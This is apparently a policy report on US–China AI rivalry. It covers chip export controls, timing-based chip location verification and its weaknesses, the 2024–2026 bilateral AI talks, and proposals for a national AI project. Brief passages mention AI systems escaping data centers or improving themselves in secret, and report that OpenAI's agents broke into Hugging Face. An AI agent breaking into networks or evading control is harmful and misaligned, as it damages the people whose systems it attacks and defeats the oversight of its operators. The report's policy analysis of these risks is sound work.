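*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how the United States could secure a national effort, covering export controls, laboratory and data-center security, and ownership of the project. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. The table compares these priorities, along with Aschenbrenner's and Anthropic's, with those of the coordination roadmaps.

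| Early step | Race-to-lead roadmaps | Coordination roadmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Tight chip controls on China | Anthropic requires them | MIRI would mostly forbid them once China signs, but requires them against outsiders; Marsh is undecided before a deal |
| Lab hardening | Aschenbrenner requires it | Plan A requires it, with the rival's auditors inside; Marsh is undecided before a deal |
| Classification | Aschenbrenner requires secrecy from China | MIRI requires limits on publishing but forbids hiding work from inspectors |
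| Merging labs into one project | Aschenbrenner requires it | Largely indifferent, if inspectors have access |
| Faster data-center construction | Aschenbrenner and Phillips-Robins and colleagues favor it | Allowed at monitored sites; MIRI's council could cap chip production |

Whether chip controls help bring about a deal depends on which government is reluctant. A larger American lead could help persuade China, as Anthropic expects, but it makes racing look safer and a tie look worse to the United States. *AI 2040* depends on China being far enough behind to want a tie and the United States being worried enough to offer one. Chip controls help meet the first condition but may undermine the second.

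Marsh also expects chip controls to encourage smuggling, which would make the world's chips harder to count, and to push China to build its own supply chain. He is somewhat more hopeful about restricting chipmaking tools, which delays Chinese production, while selling China chips that can report their location. But he isn't sure this would work, since the restrictions could also speed up China's toolmakers in the long run.

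Heavier security would stop China from stealing models, and Plan A's data centers would have to be secure enough to keep AI systems from escaping. The two approaches conflict over who would have access to the data centers. Marsh fears that hardened sites could allow AI systems to improve themselves rapidly in secret. He notes that bad security works a little like transparency. He also points out that a company has less reason to push ahead if it expects thieves to copy its models, so better security could speed up the race.

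The disagreement about classification is sharper, even though MIRI borrows some of its legal precedents from Cold War secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about making nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. Aschenbrenner wants secrecy so that American research can continue without China learning from it. MIRI wants to stop the most dangerous research in both countries and would let Chinese inspectors examine much of what remained. A classification law could serve either purpose, but if the United States moved from his plan to MIRI's, officials who had spent years keeping algorithms from China would have to start showing its inspectors training code.

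Merging the labs looks like the smallest conflict, since neither MIRI nor the AI Futures Project needs a merger. MIRI would leave data centers in private hands, and in Plan A companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training models. Marsh thinks a merger could help by ending the race among American companies, but he worries about concentrated power and doubts that a purely American project could solve alignment. The conflict with MIRI's plan comes from the secure site where Aschenbrenner would put the merged project. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet and warn that they could undermine an agreement. The merged project would have to admit Chinese inspectors to avoid becoming such a facility.

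Building data centers faster leaves more chips to find, which Marsh gives as one reason to seek a deal early. Very large sites are the easiest to detect, so the greater danger to an agreement comes from chips that end up in small or hidden clusters. To address this, Marsh would require new data centers to be ready to switch to running only approved models. Construction could then continue, but this wouldn't satisfy developers who want the sites for training, and MIRI's possible cap on chip production would limit them further.

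### Knowing where the chips are

Both kinds of roadmap depend on knowing where AI chips are. Anthropic wants to stop smuggling, which requires finding out which chips have reached China and how. MIRI and the AI Futures Project want a register because data centers must be found before they can be inspected. Marsh thinks Washington could begin without China's consent, using intelligence agencies abroad and, at home, the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies. Under a later agreement, the register could become international or be compared with a Chinese one.

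An anti-smuggling program doesn't need to reveal where America's own chips are, while an agreement would require Washington to open its register of them to Beijing. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough, because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips. Washington could build the register now for its own use, but the register would help a later agreement only if China could check it.

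## Chip export controls and the dispute over tracking chips

The US government already collects some of the information that a register of AI chips would need, but it does so to keep the chips from China. Its export controls began in 2022 as limits on what companies could ship there. By late 2026 they also covered Chinese firms that rent computing power in other countries, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was about to require some foreign customers to run software that reports their chips' location. Treaty inspectors could use much the same technology, but the Chinese government first encountered it as an American proposal to track chips sold abroad.

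### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first broad limits on AI chips in October 2022. Companies needed a license to sell chips to China above certain levels of computing power and connection speed. Nvidia began selling versions with slower connections to China, and in October 2023 BIS rewrote the thresholds to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip weak enough to stay within the new limits.

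In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world and capped chip sales to many countries. The Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration halted H20 sales by requiring a license, and in July it let them resume. In December, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), a seller could ship China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and chips that passed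 through the United States on the way to China were subject to a 25 percent tariff.

After that, Beijing did much of the restricting itself. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under Chinese import licenses (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company had to keep most of the chips it could buy outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 the company said, without giving a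 reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

### Rented chips and three bills

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can still rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. A rule that BIS (2026) announced in mid-November is meant to close that route. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, a measure BIS uses to compare chips. That is about as much as 750 H200s provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

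Much of the rule concerns records, and exporters are expected to keep evidence of how a foreign data center checks who owns its customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data center that installed its chips years ago may also need a license if it starts renting more of them to Chinese firms. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licenses for advanced chips because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

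Congress was moving in the same direction. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense act, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking machines, first through talks with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan and then, if necessary, by applying American rules to their companies. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported chips haven't reached China. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had commented on the bills without endorsing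 them.

The Chip Security Act leaves a lot of room for choice in how to track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a House committee's version called only for "periodic" inspections, which would let an owner move smuggled chips before inspectors arrived. Rehman's comparison with arms control is fair. MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, relies on inspections at short notice.

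The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could meet it, though they never put this in writing. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia will use it to confirm their identity and location during BIS inspections.

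### How a chip can prove where it is

Satellite positioning is a poor way to track AI chips. The signals often don't get through data-center walls, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says they can be faked with about $200 of equipment. IAPS favors timing the chip's replies to messages from "landmark" servers in known places.

To check a chip's location, a landmark server sends it an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and records how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

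If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way. Light in glass fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A very cautious inspector might allow for a radio link, where signals travel at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, and raise the limit to 1,500 kilometers. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes at least 2 milliseconds, at most 8 are left for travel, and the limit in fiber falls to 800 kilometers.

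If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that reply shows that the chip isn't in mainland China. Even Hainan, the large Chinese island closest to Malaysia, is about 1,900 kilometers away. But if the server is in Hanoi, less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, the same reply wouldn't rule out a chip in China. Inspectors there would need an answer within about a millisecond, which would put the chip within 100 kilometers.

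The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't easily make it look closer, with two exceptions. If inspectors estimate distance from ordinary internet speeds instead of the speed of light, a smuggler with a private fiber line could reply faster than expected and make the chip seem nearer. Tee and Happel also warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and whoever has the key could presumably answer from a machine next to the landmark server. They propose identifying each chip by small physical quirks of its hardware instead of a key, a method that has worked in small tests.

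IAPS estimates accuracy at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, gives a median of about 60 miles (100 kilometers). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, for a best case of about 20 miles (30 kilometers). All but the top of the IAPS range would usually be accurate enough to identify the country a chip is in.

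Cost isn't much of an obstacle to verifying chips' location. IAPS estimated that a simple system would take less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, cites a higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each. Nvidia sold more than that to China every day in the autumn of 2026.

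### The same reply under an embargo and under a treaty

A BIS official would use the timed reply to check whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still outside China, and an inspector under an agreement like MIRI's would use it to check whether a chip is near the data center where its owner registered it. Both would compare a signed reply with a list of serial numbers and places. IAPS recommends such a list for enforcing export controls, because it is much harder to keep faking a location that has to match a registry. In either case, a chip that stopped replying would be suspicious, and someone would have to check in person.

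Enforcing the embargo and checking a Chinese register require servers in different places. For the embargo, Washington can put servers in any country willing to host them. Those servers reveal little about where a chip legitimately in Beijing is, since a reply that takes 20 milliseconds to reach Seoul could have come from anywhere in a large part of northeastern China. To check a Chinese register, Beijing would have to let someone run landmark servers close to Chinese data centers, and it would presumably want its own servers near data centers in Virginia and Texas in return. Even then, an accuracy of 20 miles can't distinguish a declared building from a hidden one in the same city, so inspectors would still need to visit.

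A treaty would also have to detect cheating by governments, which are more capable than smugglers. IAPS thinks that location checks combined with a registry would make large-scale cheating impractical for most smugglers, but it makes an exception for governments. A state intelligence service might be able to open chips and extract their keys in bulk, which a shell company in Southeast Asia probably can't do. Software that works well against smugglers for several years could therefore still fail to detect cheating by China or the United States.

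### Nvidia's summons in July 2025

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore using location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern." On July 31, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume selling the H20 to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "back doors" in the chip. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features in exported chips.

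Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware. Transformer notes that a location check needs none of these, and the method IAPS recommends wouldn't expose the data a chip is processing. But Nvidia had long worried that talk of tracking would make foreign customers distrust its products, and the summons gave it more reason to worry. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, which Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell in China again.

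Nvidia later built the feature anyway. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* describes it as optional software that measures delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. A year later Nvidia made it compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, and American officials will receive the information.

Beijing's concern about remote shutdown was also plausible. IAPS discusses "region locking," which would disable or slow a chip that can't prove its location. The Chip Security Act doesn't go that far. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring one, a difference that could reasonably concern a Chinese regulator.

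### Whether enforcement spoils the tool

Ding warned that tighter controls would make it harder to cooperate through devices built into chips, and the events of 2025 partly support him. The regulator acted before any American law required tracking, when it appeared only in a bill and a line in a policy plan. If proposals were enough to prompt a national security complaint about location checks, years of using the checks against Chinese companies will probably strengthen the objection. Officials in Beijing who have spent those years telling companies to avoid traceable chips would then have to explain why a treaty should depend on such chips.

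Yet Beijing had other reasons to turn against the H20. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes China's later limits on the H200 to a wish to depend less on American technology. When the government granted import licenses, companies took the chips. If the security complaint mostly served industrial policy, dropping the idea of tracking might have gained Washington little trust.

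Both explanations may be partly right, and the public evidence isn't enough to distinguish between them. Neither shows how Beijing would respond to a system that it helped to run and that let China check American chips too, because the regulator was objecting to Americans tracking chips in China.

The American system itself probably won't survive. Fleet Intelligence belongs to an American company that uses it to help BIS, so China is very unlikely to accept its reports as neutral. The underlying measurement could survive, because it relies on the speed of light, which is the same whoever owns the server. The two governments could write new software for the same chips, examine it together and run landmark servers in each other's territory. By then, chipmakers would have learned from real smugglers which parts of the method fail.

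Washington could make that later step easier with little sacrifice. The security of a timed reply depends on the secret key and the speed of light, so Nvidia could publish the rest of the method for Chinese engineers to inspect without helping smugglers much. Congress could also ban remote shutdown. This would rule out region locking, which some officials may want for catching smugglers, but it would remove the feature that China has most reason to fear.

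### Controls as something to trade

A shortage of advanced AI chips in China can be useful both to people who want a US lead and to people who want an international agreement. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, estimates in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that the United States owns roughly ten times as many of these chips as China, and he wants to preserve that gap. The gap can also help a negotiator, because there are fewer chips to find in China and Beijing may want more of them badly enough to bargain.

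In December 2024 China responded to the Biden administration's widening chip restrictions by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. During the 2025 trade war it also restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and this pressure helped make Washington back down, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

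The two sides reached a truce that autumn. The United States suspended for one year a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. China suspended its new rare-earth controls and paused the minerals ban. In November 2026, about a week after the remote-access rule angered its Commerce Ministry, China extended the pause on the minerals ban to January 27, 2027. The pause on further rare-earth controls was due to end on January 10.

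The bargain shows that both governments will suspend controls for a fixed period when the other side does the same. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to offer China relief in return for limits on AI. But Washington used its concession to get minerals, and neither side promised anything about the safety of its models. China gained its bargaining power by creating controls of its own. Chung dislikes the result because front companies could multiply while the American rule was suspended, and China could use the time to improve its system for restricting rare earths.

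Congress may soon make such trades harder. If the AI Overwatch Act bars Blackwell sales for 18 months, a president couldn't offer Blackwells to Beijing then unless the law allowed a waiver. Supporters of a lasting lead will see this as protection against a bad deal. A president who wanted an AI agreement would also have less to offer at the start of negotiations, though a promise to let the ban lapse might help near the end.

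### China's own chips

Whether chips remain a useful bargaining tool depends on how soon China can do without foreign ones. Chinese output is growing quickly from a low base. In 2025, Transformer cited reports of efforts to triple China's AI chip production in 2026. That is compatible with the estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei's output is 4 percent of Nvidia's, because Huawei can grow fast and still lose ground to a much larger company that is growing faster.

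China also needs foreign help to make its chips. According to Chung, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC supplied Huawei with millions of advanced chips through a failure to follow the rules. He adds that China can still buy older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and that some experts think these can make Huawei's current AI chips. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, expected about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Demand for smuggled chips is another sign of dependence. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illicitly in three months.

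Chan told Congress that the controls had spurred China's chip industry, but Chung thinks Beijing would have built one anyway. The H200 episode shows that loosening the controls didn't bring Chinese demand back in full, though it doesn't settle their disagreement. James concluded that the chips became available too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market. With 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, an American offer to sell more of them wouldn't have been worth much to Beijing.

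Computing power abroad may be a better offer. Beijing made Chinese companies keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, and it protested when Washington moved to restrict those companies' access to foreign data centers. Chung suggests renting chips to Chinese customers instead of selling them, since the American owner could cut off access in a crisis. Rented chips would also stay in places where American officials can already inspect records, and BIS could allow the rentals by granting licenses under its new rule. China would have good reason to dislike this arrangement, because its companies would depend on a supplier that could shut them out.

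Chips made in China would be much harder for an outsider to count because they don't carry Nvidia's keys and their sales records are held in China. An agreement could still cover them if Beijing declared what its factories made and let inspectors check, as MIRI's draft would require, but the United States would lose its independent way of testing those declarations. The AI Futures Project expects cheating to be slow because few chips would be hidden, but that would be little reassurance if most of Huawei's chips were missing from the register.

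Marsh tentatively proposes restricting China's access to chipmaking machines but selling it traceable chips, so that an agreement could cover more of China's computing power. Congress is close to restricting the machines through the Match Act, but the AI Overwatch Act would prohibit selling China the most attractive chips. Beijing has spent more than a year teaching its companies to be wary of any chip that can report its location to Americans.

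## US–China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

The United States and China discussed the dangers of AI during their dispute over chips. They met in Geneva in May 2024, and each side came away complaining about the other. That November the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks then lapsed for more than a year. In 2026 the two governments started a regular dialogue and promised to set up a channel for AI incidents, even as the United States tightened its chip controls again. Coordination can evidently begin during a race, but neither country has yet accepted any limit on developing AI.

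### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping launched the talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Four people who attended the Geneva meeting that followed told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic question and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

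Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the official accounts differed just as much. The Americans said they had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others. Beijing said its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure."

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap." He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so the danger of losing control of it seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and went to Geneva, doubts that China is that uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He points out that leaders of China's top labs complain openly about lacking computing power. If he is right, the Chinese delegation may have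 played down the danger because discussing it wouldn't get China any chips.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but a government could leave the launch decision to a person and still use AI to detect incoming missiles and advise its president. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal." It required little of either side, because neither had announced any plan to let software decide on a launch. Neither government renounced the promise when they clashed over chips and minerals a few weeks later.

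### A dialogue and an incident channel

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks and found little interest. Interest grew after Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on AI governance, because they thought the winner of the race would take everything.

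After the May summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Researchers at Fudan University noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating talks on AI, which in 2024 had been part of diplomacy and scientific exchange. They expected the agenda to include export controls and model governance.

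The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks and just before Xi's state visit to Washington (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

On September 25 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another session by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." The Chinese version is nearly identical, except that it refers to "AI" wherever the Americans wrote "SI." ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name doesn't mean that the two governments are discussing the systems MIRI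 wants to ban. He said Xi liked the term. Beijing would say only that it "respects the US side's wording," according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

The announcement did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents would call for using it. According to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026), Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Analysts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other and assign technical staff to do it.

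The attack on Hugging Face shows why the reporting rules matter. OpenAI's agents broke in between July 11 and 13, and the company said it discovered on July 20 that they were probably responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese network instead, Beijing could have spent a week investigating an American attack before Washington knew what to tell it. Triolo also warned that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A useful warning might reveal a new model's capabilities, which Aschenbrenner's security measures are meant to hide.

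### What the leaders said after Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and he expected competition to continue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His department then helped draft new chip curbs, which Washington issued days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent, who was in charge of the dialogue, was thus also involved in tightening the controls that China had complained about in Geneva.

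The meeting lasted about an hour. In its account, China promised greater cooperation on AI (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*) and did not mention chip controls (Head Topics, *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act on its own in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

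This covers much more than the Lima promise but is vaguer. Neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Bessent didn't say which actions counted as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He thought commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations unless governments specified which decisions humans had to make.

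Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was still a change, since he had said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," as quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But at the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins" and that he wanted to sell China only older chips, if any. Press accounts of Shenzhen don't mention a second formal session of the dialogue, which both governments had promised by the end of November.

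The two governments haven't agreed to limit the size of training runs, the abilities of models or the number of chips either may own. They also haven't agreed on inspections, a register of chips or a way to pause if a danger appears, and they haven't defined a penalty for failing to report an incident.

Trump's descriptions of Beijing's position are hard to reconcile. Before the September summit he said that China also wanted to leave AI where it was. Afterward, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. China's published accounts of the summits contain no request for a slowdown, though such a request from Xi would matter to anyone planning a coordination roadmap.

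### What China proposes

Much of China's own program for governing AI concerns access to the technology. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that supported open-source AI and help for developing countries. The plan also called for systems to test AI for risks, share information about threats and respond to emergencies.

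China followed this in July 2026 with a plan that covers eight areas, including better access to computing power, more high-quality data and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). At the same Shanghai conference, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). On November 13, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more cooperation with the United States on AI and objected to treating technology too much as a security issue, the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV (2026) reported.

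These proposals conflict with the American coordination roadmaps as well as the chip controls. MIRI's draft would stop developers from publishing the most capable models, while China promotes open-source development. Building up computing power in more countries would also give inspectors more places to search. Both MIRI and the AI Futures Project start with a deal between Washington and Beijing. But Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue as one of several other routes.

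Xi says AI must stay under human control, which is also MIRI's central concern. At Shenzhen he told Trump that their countries should work together to ensure this. MIRI concludes that governments should forbid superintelligence for now, but Xi has not publicly drawn that conclusion. He has said the two countries have the ability and the responsibility to develop AI while keeping it under control.

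### Why 2026 went further than 2024

One explanation is that both countries had a scare. The timing fits, since the Trump administration took an interest in talks within weeks of Mythos's release. The Hugging Face attack came two months after the May agreement, so it can't explain that agreement, but by September it had given the negotiators a real case of the runaway AI that Chinese officials had called academic. Yet Americans and Chinese may have been afraid of different things. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair," which sounds more like fear of falling behind than fear of losing control of AI. A country afraid of falling behind would want a warning about American cyberattacks, but might also want to speed up its own research.

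Looser chip controls could also have made Beijing more willing to talk. The United States allowed sales of H200 chips in January, four months before China agreed to the dialogue. But Washington tightened the controls in November, and China pledged more cooperation on AI within days. If China had joined the talks only because of the earlier concession, it would have had reason to leave then. It may yet retaliate when the trade truce runs out in January. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing had reason to stay close to Trump to prevent further controls. If so, tighter controls gave China a motive to keep talking, as expected under Anthropic's plan, though talking is far easier than accepting a limit.

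The last possibility is that the Americans asked for less. The Lima agreement is good evidence for this, because China made the nuclear promise while chip controls were tight and before Mythos existed. An incident channel was also close to what Beijing had proposed in its 2025 plan. But as far as public accounts show, the Americans at Geneva raised concerns and exchanged views, and didn't demand a treaty either. The 2026 request was less threatening mainly because it concerned hacking and accidents that could hurt both countries, and didn't begin with China's misuse of AI.

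Xi seems to have wanted a channel for AI talks since 2023, so the larger change was in Washington. The scare over Mythos probably brought the Trump administration back to the talks, and the modest agenda let both governments agree without giving up any ground in the AI race. The chip concession was probably the least important factor. Both governments' reluctance to give up ground would also explain why the talks have stopped short of a chip register or inspections, which would require both countries to give up some secrecy.

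Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. Some Americans also worry that the United States could lose its lead through the talks. Remler's former colleagues in government remember negotiations over trade and cybersecurity that they now think left American companies worse off, and the Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and wins concessions. Beijing had not won concessions on chips by November, when Washington was tightening its controls.

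Putting AI under the trade negotiators has made it easier to keep the talks going, because those teams meet often. It also ties the talks to disputes over soybeans, tariffs and rare earths, so the two governments could lose their regular AI meetings if the trade truce collapses in January.

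## A hardened national project or a joint international one

The talks between Washington and Beijing have not settled who should build the most powerful AI systems, which private companies build now. Some Americans want to move the work into one heavily guarded national project that China can't steal from or sabotage, while others want several countries to build and control the systems together. Both groups need model weights that nobody can steal, but they disagree about who should be allowed into the facilities. A third proposal would leave each side's projects open to sabotage, to deter both from racing for dominance.

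### From the commission's call to the Genesis Mission

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a national project its first recommendation in November 2024. Its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that puts defense orders ahead of others.

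Both of the commissioners' specific requests concern speed and scale. Their recommendation does not cover guarding the weights, controlling the system or dealing with China once the United States has the system. Axios (2025) found a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, but Congress has not created the program.

Donald Trump made the same comparison a year later in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The order never mentions AGI. It directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, train models for particular sciences and let AI agents run experiments. Outside collaborators must pass strict vetting and follow classification and export rules, though officials are also supposed to look for opportunities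 to work with scientists abroad.

FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that by late November 2026 about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. Companies had pledged another $2.5 billion, partly in computing power and access to models. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the mission, said a lack of money was limiting it. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion budget for his department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft would cap Genesis work at about $468 million. Gil has also denied that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang's (2026) *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

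The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses Trump's preferred name for AI, but the awards brought the first year's total to 297 separate science projects. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Gil wants to double the productivity of the country's $1 trillion in annual research spending within a decade and declined to define success by a single moonshot. So the government has adopted the commission's historical comparison but not its goal. Genesis could still make a national project easier to start, because the Energy Department is writing rules for vetting outsiders and sharing models with companies.

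### Gladstone's guarded project

The most detailed plan for a real national project comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone AI, an American company that studies the national security risks of AI. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces veterans, intelligence officers and AI researchers, and published the results in April 2025 with long passages blacked out. Most of their sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the more alarming claims, including that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

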